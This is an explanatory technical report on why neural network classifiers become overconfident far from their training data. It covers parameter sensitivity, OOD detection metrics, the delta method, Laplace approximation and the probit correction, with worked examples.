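# Parameter sensitivity and the trustworthiness of neural network predictions far from the training data

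## What a classifier's confidence means, and what happens to it far from the training data

Parameter sensitivity is how much a neural network's output for a given input changes when the network's weights change slightly. It differs from input to input, and researchers use it to help judge whether to trust a prediction, mainly when the input is unlike anything in the training data. People more commonly use the probability that a classifier assigns to its answer. That probability has a fairly definite meaning near the training data but loses that meaning farther away.

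### From weights to probabilities

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple function. The last layer omits that function and outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number.

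Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and the next-to-last layer has turned a photograph into two numbers, 1 and 0.5. If the cat weights are 1 and 2, the cat logit is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. Weights of 0 and 2 give dog a logit of 1, and weights of 1 and −2 give fox a logit of 0. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, so the softmax probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Only the gaps between logits matter, so adding 100 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. The network's "confidence" usually means the largest of these probabilities.

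Suppose an annotator has labelled the photograph "cat". The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the labelled class. The loss is 0.41 here and would be 2.41 if the label were "fox". Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss over the training set. On cleanly labelled data, the loss never quite reaches zero, so pushing the logits further apart can always lower it a little more.

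Labels are often inconsistent, though. Suppose 100 training photographs produce nearly the same numbers inside the network, and annotators labelled 70 of them cat, 20 dog and 10 fox. The average loss over those photographs is lowest when the network outputs exactly 70%, 20% and 10%. So near the training data, a softmax probability roughly estimates how often people give that label to similar inputs. The estimate is imperfect. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) points out that accurate networks are often poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence does not match how often they are right. Where there are no training photographs, no term in the loss pulls the probability towards any particular value.

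### Noise in the labels and lack of knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain for two different reasons, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate with heads and tails. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome, as when a fair coin is tossed, and studying the coin for longer does not reduce it. In classification it appears as noise in the labels. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about the coin, but a dictionary settles it. The boundary between the two kinds depends on the setup. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the learner has one feature and separate completely when it has two, so adding the second feature removes noise that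 had counted as irreducible.

As a rule of thumb, epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, is low where training points are dense and should rise where they are sparse (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*).

An ordinarily trained network has no output for epistemic uncertainty. Training returns one setting of the weights, and the softmax probability is calculated as if that setting were correct. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that such a network "captures aleatoric but no epistemic uncertainty". *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) argues that the same is true of any single probabilistic predictor, because it relies entirely on one hypothesis.

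An ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task, can reveal uncertainty that a single network's confidence does not show. *JUCAL* (2026) contrasts two cases. In one, every member spreads its probability evenly over the classes. In the other, every member puts nearly all its probability on a single class, but the members disagree about which. With three classes and three networks that each favor a different one, the average is about one third per class in both cases. Someone who had only one of the disagreeing networks would see a confidence near 100% and no sign of the disagreement.

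### Why scaling an input produces certainty

Far enough from the training data, a large family of networks becomes nearly certain of one class instead of dividing its confidence evenly among the classes. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks, which apply the rectified linear unit after each layer. This function leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For almost any input $x$, the softmax probability of some class tends to 1 as $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$.

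The proof needs only a few steps.

For a given input, each ReLU is either on (it passes its number through) or off (it outputs zero). While this on/off pattern stays fixed, the network computes a single linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$, with one row of the matrix $V$ and one offset in $a$ for each class. The inputs that share a pattern form one linear region of the input space. A network with finitely many ReLUs has finitely many patterns, and so finitely many linear regions.

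The regions are convex and have flat sides, so a straight line that leaves a region cannot come back to it. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ moves away from the origin in a straight line. This path can cross only finitely many regions, each at most once, so it eventually stays in one region that extends infinitely far.

From there on, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the class's row of $V$ and the angle brackets denote the sum of products from the earlier example. The gap between two logits is $\alpha \langle v_k - v_l, x\rangle$ plus a constant, so it grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Some class has the steepest slope. (This is where "almost any" comes in. Two classes could tie, but if no two rows of $V$ are identical, ties occur only on a set of inputs with zero volume.) The softmax probability of the steepest class is

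$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-(\text{gap to class } l)}},$$

and every exponential in the sum shrinks to nothing as the gaps grow.

The cat, dog and fox example shows how quickly this happens. If the photograph already lies in its outermost region and the offsets are zero, scaling the input scales the logits by the same factor.

| Scale factor | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|
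| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 10, 5, 0 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 20, 10, 0 | 99.995% |

The extra certainty comes from extending a linear formula past the region where data shaped it, and nothing in the training set supports it. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a constant before the softmax, does not remove the effect, because a gap between logits that grows without limit still does so after the division. Not every classifier behaves this way. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose logits fade to zero with distance from the training points, approach an even split over the classes. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the reliance on one weight setting and show that averaging over the plausible weights can keep the limiting confidence below 1. The idea of averaging goes back to MacKay's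 *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*.

### How much of this applies to real inputs

The theorem applies to inputs scaled up without limit, but real inputs are bounded. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a photograph can't be scaled up indefinitely. Text is a sequence of units from a finite vocabulary, so it can't be multiplied by a number at all. The theorem also doesn't give the distance at which the classifier becomes certain.

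The proof is also limited to networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU, plus the usual pooling operations. It does not cover layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard spread and so cancels much of the effect of scaling. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that a single such layer is enough to stabilise a network's behaviour far from the data. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, normally contain many layers of this type or a close relative, so applying the theorem to them would require a separate argument.

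Still, the experiments suggest that inputs need not be scaled very far for the problem to appear. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and searched for the smallest factor by which they could multiply each one to push confidence to 99.9%. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 8.1 for one trained on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range of pixel values, confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of them on each of the four training sets they tried. A training method they devised, which penalises confidence on and around noise, raised the CIFAR-10 factor to 45.3, so the effect still occurred but required more scaling.

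Confidence does fall on ordinary unfamiliar images that have not been scaled, but not nearly far enough. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, where an even split across the ten classes would have been 10%. The digit network averaged 82% on handwritten letters and 49% on greyscale photographs, so its confidence fell least on the images that most resembled digits. Networks without ReLU can be overconfident too. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier with a smooth activation function and got an average confidence of 91%.

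### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. For a digit classifier, handwritten letters are near-OOD, because they resemble the training images, and photographs of frogs are far-OOD. An OOD detection method scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those that score above a threshold. To test a method, researchers usually mix held-out images from the training source with images from another dataset and check how well the scores separate the two sets.

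OOD detection is a convenient but indirect test of epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best possible OOD score is the probability of the input under the unfamiliar source divided by its probability under the familiar one. That ratio does not involve the classifier, and the network can still reliably classify an input from a new source.

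The standard measure of a detector's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Anyone who deploys a detector has to pick a threshold, and FPR95 measures performance at one. It is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, so its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive. In this report, it means the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for OOD detection, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) also count familiar inputs as positive, but *What Information Matters?* (2026) defines FPR95 as the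 share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged.

The choice of positive class does not affect the AUROC, since reversing both the labels and the scores leaves the ranking probability unchanged, but it can change the FPR95 substantially. For example, a test set might contain 100 familiar inputs, 90 with low unfamiliarity scores and 10 with very high ones, and 100 OOD inputs that all score in between. The AUROC is 90% whichever class is positive. Accepting 95 of the familiar inputs requires a threshold so high that every OOD input is accepted too, for an FPR95 of 100%. Flagging 95 of the OOD inputs instead also flags only the 10 high-scoring familiar inputs, for an FPR95 of 10%.

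Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) warn in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that papers define FPR95 differently and that some never state which definition they use. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) adds that studies cite one another while switching conventions without explanation. The definition is therefore worth checking before comparing FPR95 values from two papers.

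### Same probability, different dependence on the weights

Softmax confidence is the obvious score for a detector to use, and it works better than the theorem would suggest. But it doesn't account for how the probability depends on the weights. Suppose one corner pixel is black (zero) in every training image. The first-layer weights attached to that pixel multiply zero throughout training, so the loss does not depend on them. Their final values depend only on their random starting values and any general shrinkage of the weights.

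Suppose the corner is black as usual in a new image A but bright in another new image B. The network may output the same probability for both, but its prediction for B depends partly on weights that no training example constrained. A second training run from a different random start could therefore put B in another class without changing A's class.

The same thing happens in much simpler models. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh plot several weight settings for a logistic regression, all of them plausible given two groups of labelled points, and the resulting predictions differ substantially. A single predicted probability therefore doesn't show how much it would change if the weights shifted to another setting that fits the training data about equally well.

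## Measuring sensitivity before and after the outputs are normalised

A classifier's dependence on its weights is easiest to measure on the logits, before the softmax. Change one weight by a tiny amount, record how far each logit moves per unit of change, and repeat for every weight. The resulting table of derivatives is the Jacobian, $J$. It has one row per class and one column per weight, with entries

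$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial w_j},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $w_j$ is the $j$-th weight. Each input has its own Jacobian, because the same weight can matter a great deal for one photograph and not at all for another.

The photograph in the cat, dog and fox example reached the last layer as the numbers 1 and 0.5, so those are the derivatives of the cat logit with respect to its two weights. Raising the second cat weight by 0.1 raises the cat logit by 0.05 and leaves the dog and fox logits unchanged. Weights in earlier layers usually affect all three logits. Backpropagation, the procedure that training already uses to compute derivatives, computes the derivatives for those weights with one backward pass per class.

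If the weights change by a small vector $\delta w$, the logits change by about $J\,\delta w$. To turn this into a measure of uncertainty, one also has to know how far the weights could plausibly move. Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method*, keep the two ingredients apart. Parameter sensitivity is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. Parameter uncertainty is the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each weight varies across the plausible weights and which weights vary together. For a single logit whose row of the Jacobian is $g$, the two combine into the logit variance:

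$$\operatorname{Var}(z) \approx g\,\Sigma\,g^{\top}.$$

Statisticians call this the delta method. According to *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025), it takes about one gradient computation per input once $\Sigma$ is available. Computing $\Sigma$ is the hard part because the matrix is so large. Even the small digit classifier that Nilsen and colleagues used, with 93,322 weights, would have had a full covariance matrix of 8.7 billion entries, so practical methods approximate it.

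### Passing the change through the softmax

The same calculation works for probabilities, with one extra factor. Write $S$ for the sum of the exponentiated logits, so that $p_i = e^{z_i}/S$ and $\ln p_i = z_i - \ln S$. The derivative of $\ln S$ with respect to $z_j$ is $e^{z_j}/S$, which is just $p_j$. So $\ln p_i$ changes at the rate $1 - p_i$ when its own logit rises and at the rate $-p_j$ when another logit $z_j$ rises. Multiplying by $p_i$ converts a change in $\ln p_i$ into a change in $p_i$:

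$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1-p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = -p_i p_j \quad (j \neq i).$$

In matrix form, these derivatives are $\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$, where $\operatorname{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to the weights is

$$(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^{\top})\,J.$$

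For the example photograph, the cat row of the softmax matrix is 0.223 for cat, −0.163 for dog and −0.060 for fox. The rise of 0.05 in the cat logit therefore raises the probability of cat by about 1.1 percentage points, and lowers dog by about 0.8 and fox by about 0.3.

With two classes, only the gap between the logits matters. Writing $z$ for that gap and $p$ for the probability of the first class, the formula reduces to

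$$dp = p(1-p)\,dz.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and to about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$.

The delta method can use either Jacobian. Nilsen and colleagues differentiate after the softmax, so their estimates are variances of probabilities. Their networks classified handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and wrong predictions had higher variance on average than right ones. The variance of a probability is therefore informative, at least on inputs that resemble the training data. The problem is that the softmax matrix removes some of the sensitivity.

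### Common shifts and saturation

Each row of $\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$ sums to zero, so raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change any probability. *CLOOB* (2021) states this property as the all-ones vector being an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. The probabilities stay the same for shifts of any size, because adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by the same $e^c$.

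Because of this invariance, the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the logits only through the probabilities, doesn't constrain their common level. Plausible weights can therefore produce very different common levels but the same predictions. Suppose two logits each have a standard deviation of 5 across the plausible weights but always shift by the same amount. Either logit's variance would suggest that the prediction is fragile, although the gap between them never changes. For a softmax classifier, the relevant quantity is the variance of the gap, $\operatorname{Var}(z_i) + \operatorname{Var}(z_j) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(z_i, z_j)$. However, energy and maximum-logit scores use the common level to detect unfamiliar inputs.

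Saturation affects the gaps themselves. As $p$ approaches 0 or 1, $p(1-p)$ shrinks towards zero, so a change in the gap hardly moves the probability. For more than two classes, *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) bounds the eigenvalues of the softmax matrix using terms of the form $2p_i(1-p_i)$, which never exceed 1/2. If the top class has probability 99.9%, every such term is below 0.002. A small change in the logits then produces a change in the probabilities at most 0.002 times as large. (The bound is also about 0.002 for an even split over a thousand classes, because each probability is then small to begin with. So a small derivative doesn't always mean that the network is confident.)

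Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so the shift cannot be recovered from them. Saturation compresses the differences between probabilities, but exact probabilities would still determine every gap between logits, because the logarithm of $p_i/p_j$ is exactly $z_i - z_j$. Computers round the probabilities, however. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the larger of two class probabilities rounds to exactly 1 once the gap passes about 17, so gaps of 20 and 200 both give 1.

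### Two inputs with the same probability

A model with two weights is enough to show saturation. Its logit is $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the sigmoid of $z$ is the probability of the first class. Across the plausible weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 1, but $w_1$ has variance 0.01 and $w_2$ has variance 4. The variances could differ this much if the first feature varied widely in the training data and the second was nearly always close to zero, like the black corner pixel in the previous section.

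Input A has features (4, 0) and input B has features (0, 4). At the mean weights, both have a logit of 4 and a probability of 0.982.

The model is linear, so the Jacobian of its logit is the feature vector, which is (4, 0) for A and (0, 4) for B. The two predictions therefore have gradients of the same size, and they would be equally fragile if both weights could move equally far. But $\Sigma$ gives the first weight a variance of 0.01 and the second a variance of 4. The logit variance is $4^2 \times 0.01 = 0.16$ for A and $4^2 \times 4 = 64$ for B, so the standard deviations are 0.4 and 8.

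At a probability of 0.982, the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.0177. To first order, the standard deviation of the probability is $0.0177 \times 0.4 \approx 0.007$ for A and $0.0177 \times 8 \approx 0.14$ for B. The factor is the same for both inputs, so B's standard deviation is still 20 times A's.

If B moves three times as far from the origin, to (0, 12), its logit rises to 12 and the logit's standard deviation rises to 24. But the probability rises to 0.999994 and the factor $p(1-p)$ falls to about 0.000006, so the first-order standard deviation of the probability is only about 0.00015. A detector that used this number would rank the distant input as much more trustworthy than A.

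| Input | Logit | SD of logit | First-order SD of probability | Actual SD of probability | Plausible weights that reverse the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (4, 0) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.007 | 0.008 | almost none |
| B, at (0, 4) | 4 | 8 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 31% |
| B moved to (0, 12) | 12 | 24 | 0.00015 | 0.45 | 31% |

The last column is easy to check. The logit at (0, 12) is $12w_2$, so the class reverses whenever $w_2$ is negative. Since $w_2$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, zero is half a standard deviation below the mean, and about 31% of a normal distribution lies below that point. The distance of the input does not enter the calculation, so the same 31% of plausible weights give the other class at (0, 4), (0, 12) and (0, 1000).

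### Why the linear approximation fails

The first-order estimate replaces the sigmoid curve with its tangent at the mean logit. At a logit of 12, the tangent is almost flat. If the logit falls by one standard deviation, from 12 to −12, the probability drops from 0.999994 to about 0.99985 along the tangent, but to 0.000006 on the actual curve.

This error comes entirely from the sigmoid, because in a linear model $J\,\delta w$ gives the change in the logit exactly. The sigmoid's slope at zero is about 40,000 times its slope at 12. In the saturated part of the curve, the slope grows by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit that the logit falls, so the tangent is reliable only if the logit's standard deviation is well below 1. A's standard deviation is 0.4, and its first-order estimate of 0.007 is close to the true value of 0.008. B's standard deviation is 8, and its first-order estimate is too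 small by a factor of three at (0, 4) and about 3,000 at (0, 12).

The failure is worst far from the training data, where people most need the measure. Scaling B up multiplies its logit and the logit's standard deviation by the same factor, but $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, so the first-order spread of the probability eventually goes to zero. Hein and colleagues proved that almost any input to a ReLU network, if scaled up far enough, reaches a region where the gaps between logits grow in this way.

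Schmitt and colleagues discuss estimating the variance of a nonlinear function of a model's output. In their example, a model estimates a one-year survival rate $\theta$, and a doctor wants the ten-year rate, $\theta^{10}$. They found the variance of $\theta^{10}$ generally harder to estimate than that of $\theta$. They also show that, under strong conditions, the error of the delta method shrinks faster than the variance itself as the number of training examples grows. But this result relies on new examples narrowing the plausible range of every weight that matters. A million more examples with $x_2 = 0$ would leave $w_2$ as uncertain as before, so the approximation at (0, 12) would not improve.

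The obvious remedy is to compute the spread on the logits and then apply the softmax to the whole distribution. In a two-class example sketched in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), passing only the best estimate of the function through the softmax puts a point far from the data in class 1 with probability 1, while passing the full range of plausible functions through it gives a prediction that better reflects the uncertainty at that point. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes several later methods that do this with a normal distribution over the logits. Averaging the resulting probabilities lowers B's confidence far more than A's.

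It's less clear how much working with logits helps on real images. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) proposes a method that requires no further training: draw several networks from the plausible weights and measure how much they disagree about the largest logit instead of its softmax probability. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compared both kinds of score on CIFAR-10. Logit scores tended to detect OOD images better than softmax scores, both for Bayesian networks and for ordinary fine-tuned ones, but the difference was modest. The paper suggests that softmax scores may be an adequate substitute that takes less computation when training data are scarce. The example of B at (0, 12) shows how badly a first-order measure on probabilities can fail, but ordinary test images may rarely be so extreme.

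### Scoring each class separately

Another option is to drop the softmax. A one-vs-all classifier applies a separate sigmoid to each logit, so each class gets its own probability, and these need not add up to 1. Training raises the sigmoid of the labelled class and lowers the others. This classifier is useful in practice because every score can be low at once, which can be read as "none of these".

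Replacing the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class removes the invariance to common shifts. As *SIDE* (2025) points out, the softmax ties each class's score to all the others, while separate sigmoids make the scores independent. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of −3, −4 and −5, but the first set gives sigmoids of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50 and the second gives 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. A network trained with a softmax needs some retraining before anyone can read its outputs this way, because its training didn't fix the common level of the logits. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) makes the switch by retraining only the last layer on the original data.

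One-vs-all sigmoids still saturate, because each one multiplies changes in its logit by $p(1-p)$. Input B would get the same 0.982 from a one-vs-all score with the same logit. The classifier can also still be certain far from the data. In the outermost linear region of a ReLU network, each logit eventually rises or falls in proportion to the scale of the input. If all the logits fall, every sigmoid goes to 0 and the classifier rejects the input, but if any logit rises, its sigmoid goes to 1.

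One-vs-all classifiers are much older than deep learning, and in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020) tested whether they improve the confidence estimates of modern networks. On blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes), one-vs-all networks were about as accurate as softmax networks and better calibrated, especially under heavy corruption. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the plain one-vs-all network also matched the softmax network in accuracy and handled corruption better.

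They also tried a variant in which each logit is minus the distance between the input's internal representation and a learned centre for the class. This is meant to make confidence fall with distance from the centres, but a softmax largely prevents that. Moving away from all the centres lowers all the logits together, the softmax discards the common drop, and confidence stays constant over infinite stretches of the input space. With separate sigmoids, confidence falls as intended. This distance-based variant had the best calibration on corrupted CIFAR images, but its accuracy on ImageNet tended to fall short of the softmax's.

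The results for OOD detection were mixed. These are the AUROC values that Padhy and colleagues report:

| Training images | OOD images | Softmax | One-vs-all | Distance-based one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 84.5% | 68.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 70.3% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 64.2% | 67.0% | 59.7% |

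Plain one-vs-all helped a lot with ten classes and hardly at all with a hundred. The distance-based variant came last in every row. Padhy and colleagues attribute this to its low confidence on familiar images it misclassified, which overlapped with its confidence on OOD images. That overlap lowers the AUROC, but it suits someone who only wants to avoid acting on wrong answers, since both groups should be rejected.

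More recently, Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, used a narrower task, training networks to recognise five conditions of apple leaves and then showing them cars, textures and flowers. Replacing the softmax with separate sigmoids raised the AUROC from 48.2% to 75.1% on cars, from 77.5% to 84.4% on textures and from 41.5% to 79.4% on flowers, with no loss of accuracy on leaves. The softmax figure for flowers is worse than guessing, so the network tended to be more confident about flowers than about the leaves it had trained on. The sigmoids corrected much of that without any OOD examples in training. Fine-tuning the softmax network on 1,600 unrelated images with an energy-based loss did better still, reaching 95.2% on flowers.

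## Correcting the confidence with the variance of the logits

Input B's probability of 0.982 comes from a single logit of 4 and does not account for the logit's standard deviation of 8. The averaged probability accounts for this spread because it is the mean of the probabilities given by all the plausible weights. For an already trained network, a Gaussian fitted to the plausible weights gives an approximation that takes little computation. Treating the network as linear in its weights gives the logit variance, and the logit is then shrunk by an amount that depends on that variance before the sigmoid is applied.

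### Fitting a Gaussian around the trained weights

Training usually adds weight decay, a small penalty on the squared size of the weights, to the cross-entropy loss. In Bayesian terms, this penalty corresponds to a prior under which each weight is normally distributed with mean zero and some variance $\sigma_0^2$. The posterior measures how plausible each setting of the weights is given the training data, and is proportional to the prior times the probability that the weights assign to the training labels. The trained weights $\hat\theta$ are approximately at a peak of the posterior.

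The Laplace approximation replaces the log of the posterior near that peak with a parabola of the same curvature. Exponentiating a parabola gives a Gaussian, here with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance

$$\Sigma = \left(H + \tfrac{1}{\sigma_0^2} I\right)^{-1},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the total loss on the training labels. If moving a weight raises the loss steeply, the weight gets a small variance. If the loss hardly changes, only the prior limits the weight. In the two-weight example, suppose the prior variance is 5, so that the prior contributes 1/5 = 0.2 to the curvature for each weight. If the training data contribute 99.8 for the first weight and 0.05 for the second, the totals are 100 and 0.25, and the variances are the familiar 0.01 and 4.

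The exact Hessian of a deep network can have negative curvature in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) therefore uses a common substitute, the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, whose curvature is never negative. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) points out that the covariance matrix is also too large to write down for many networks. Practitioners often keep only its diagonal, approximate it layer by layer, or fit the Gaussian to the last layer alone and hold the earlier weights fixed.

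### From logit variance to averaged probability

Applying the delta method before the sigmoid gives the logit variance $v = d^{\top}\Sigma d$, where $d$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights. The method treats the logit as linear in the weights, so Gaussian weights give a Gaussian logit. Its mean $m$ is the logit computed with the trained weights.

The average of a sigmoid over a Gaussian has no exact formula, but the sigmoid of $z$ is close to $\Phi(\lambda z)$ with $\lambda = \sqrt{\pi/8}$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. (This value of $\lambda$ gives both curves the same slope at zero.) And $\Phi$ is easy to average. $\Phi(\lambda z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable $\varepsilon$ falls below $\lambda z$. If $z$ is also normal, with mean $m$ and variance $v$, then $\lambda z - \varepsilon$ is normal with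 mean $\lambda m$ and variance $1 + \lambda^2 v$, and the chance that it is positive is $\Phi(\lambda m/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2 v})$. Swapping $\Phi$ back for the sigmoid $\sigma$ gives the probit correction:

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,v}}\right).$$

| Input | Logit | Logit variance | Divisor | Uncorrected probability | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (4, 0) | 4 | 0.16 | 1.03 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
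| B, at (0, 4) | 4 | 64 | 5.11 | 0.982 | 0.686 |
| B moved to (0, 12) | 12 | 576 | 15.07 | 0.999994 | 0.689 |

The correction preserves A's confidence but removes most of B's, although the network gave them the same probability. Temperature scaling can't separate them, because it divides both logits by the same constant.

The figures for B agree with the earlier count, in which about 31% of the plausible weights reversed B's class. Far from the origin, nearly every plausible setting of the weights gives a probability close to 0 or 1, so the true average must approach 69.1%. The probit correction approaches 69.0%.

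With two classes, the correction never changes the predicted class, because it divides the logit by a positive number and so keeps its sign. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the network therefore keeps its accuracy. With more classes, the correction can change the predicted class, because the usual extension divides each logit by its own divisor before the softmax. For example, logits of 4 and 3 with variances of 64 and 0 become 0.78 and 3. The extension also ignores covariances between logits, so it counts shifts common to all logits as uncertainty, even though they don't affect the softmax output.

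### How far the confidence falls

Hein and colleagues showed that an ordinary ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as its input moves far from the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the probit correction keeps the confidence of a two-class ReLU network below a limit less than 1, and that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to achieve this.

The last-layer proof is short. Let $\phi$ be the vector of numbers that reaches the last layer, and let $\hat w$ be the trained last-layer weights. The logit $\hat w^{\top}\phi$ is at most $\|\hat w\|\,\|\phi\|$ in size, where the bars denote length. Its variance $\phi^{\top}\Sigma\phi$ is at least $\lambda_{\min}\|\phi\|^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, the variance in the direction that the data constrain most tightly. Dropping the 1 from the divisor can only make the result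 larger, so the corrected logit is at most

$$\frac{\|\hat w\|\,\|\phi\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}}\,\|\phi\|} = \frac{\|\hat w\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}}}.$$

The length of $\phi$ cancels, so however long $\phi$ becomes as the input is scaled up, the confidence cannot exceed the sigmoid of this number. With a Gaussian over the weights of all the layers, the argument is similar but also involves how the slopes in the outermost linear region depend on the weights.

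An averaged probability below 1 can still be extremely close to 1. If A moves to (1000, 0), its logit rises to 1000 and the standard deviation to 100, so the corrected logit is about 16 and the averaged probability is 0.9999999. The training data fixed the first weight so tightly that A's logit is ten standard deviations above zero at any distance.

The experiments follow the theory fairly well, with one large exception. Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by 2,000 and measured the average confidence of networks trained on four image sets. Because these networks had ten or more classes, the researchers averaged the softmax over weights sampled from the Gaussian.

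| Training images | Uncorrected | Last-layer Gaussian | Gaussian on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| House numbers | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

The last-layer version brought confidence close to an even split on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but had almost no effect on MNIST, where its AUROC was 9.6%, far worse than guessing. The all-layer version (which approximates the covariance layer by layer) reached 97.3% on MNIST. On ordinary unfamiliar images, the last-layer correction raised AUROC in every pairing, but only by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Its main advantage is speed, as predicting the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds with the last-layer version, compared with 1.2 seconds without the correction and 151 seconds with the all-layer version.

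Fitting only the last layer ignores uncertainty about the features, a more basic drawback that *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists alongside the assumption of a single Gaussian peak. In the example of the bright corner pixel, the weights that no training image constrained were in the first layer, and a last-layer Gaussian holds those weights fixed. It lowers the confidence only if the bright corner pushes $\phi$ in a direction in which the last layer's weights are uncertain.

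### Choosing the prior variance

The prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ sets the strength of the correction. People often tune it after training while keeping the trained weights fixed. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence at any input falls as $\sigma_0^2$ rises and returns to the uncorrected value as $\sigma_0^2$ goes to zero. In the example, raising the prior variance from 5 to 20 increases the variance of the second weight from 4 to 10 and lowers B's averaged probability from 0.686 to 0.623. Even an infinite prior variance would lower it only to 0.588, because the data constrain the second weight a little. A's averaged probability stays at 0.980 throughout.

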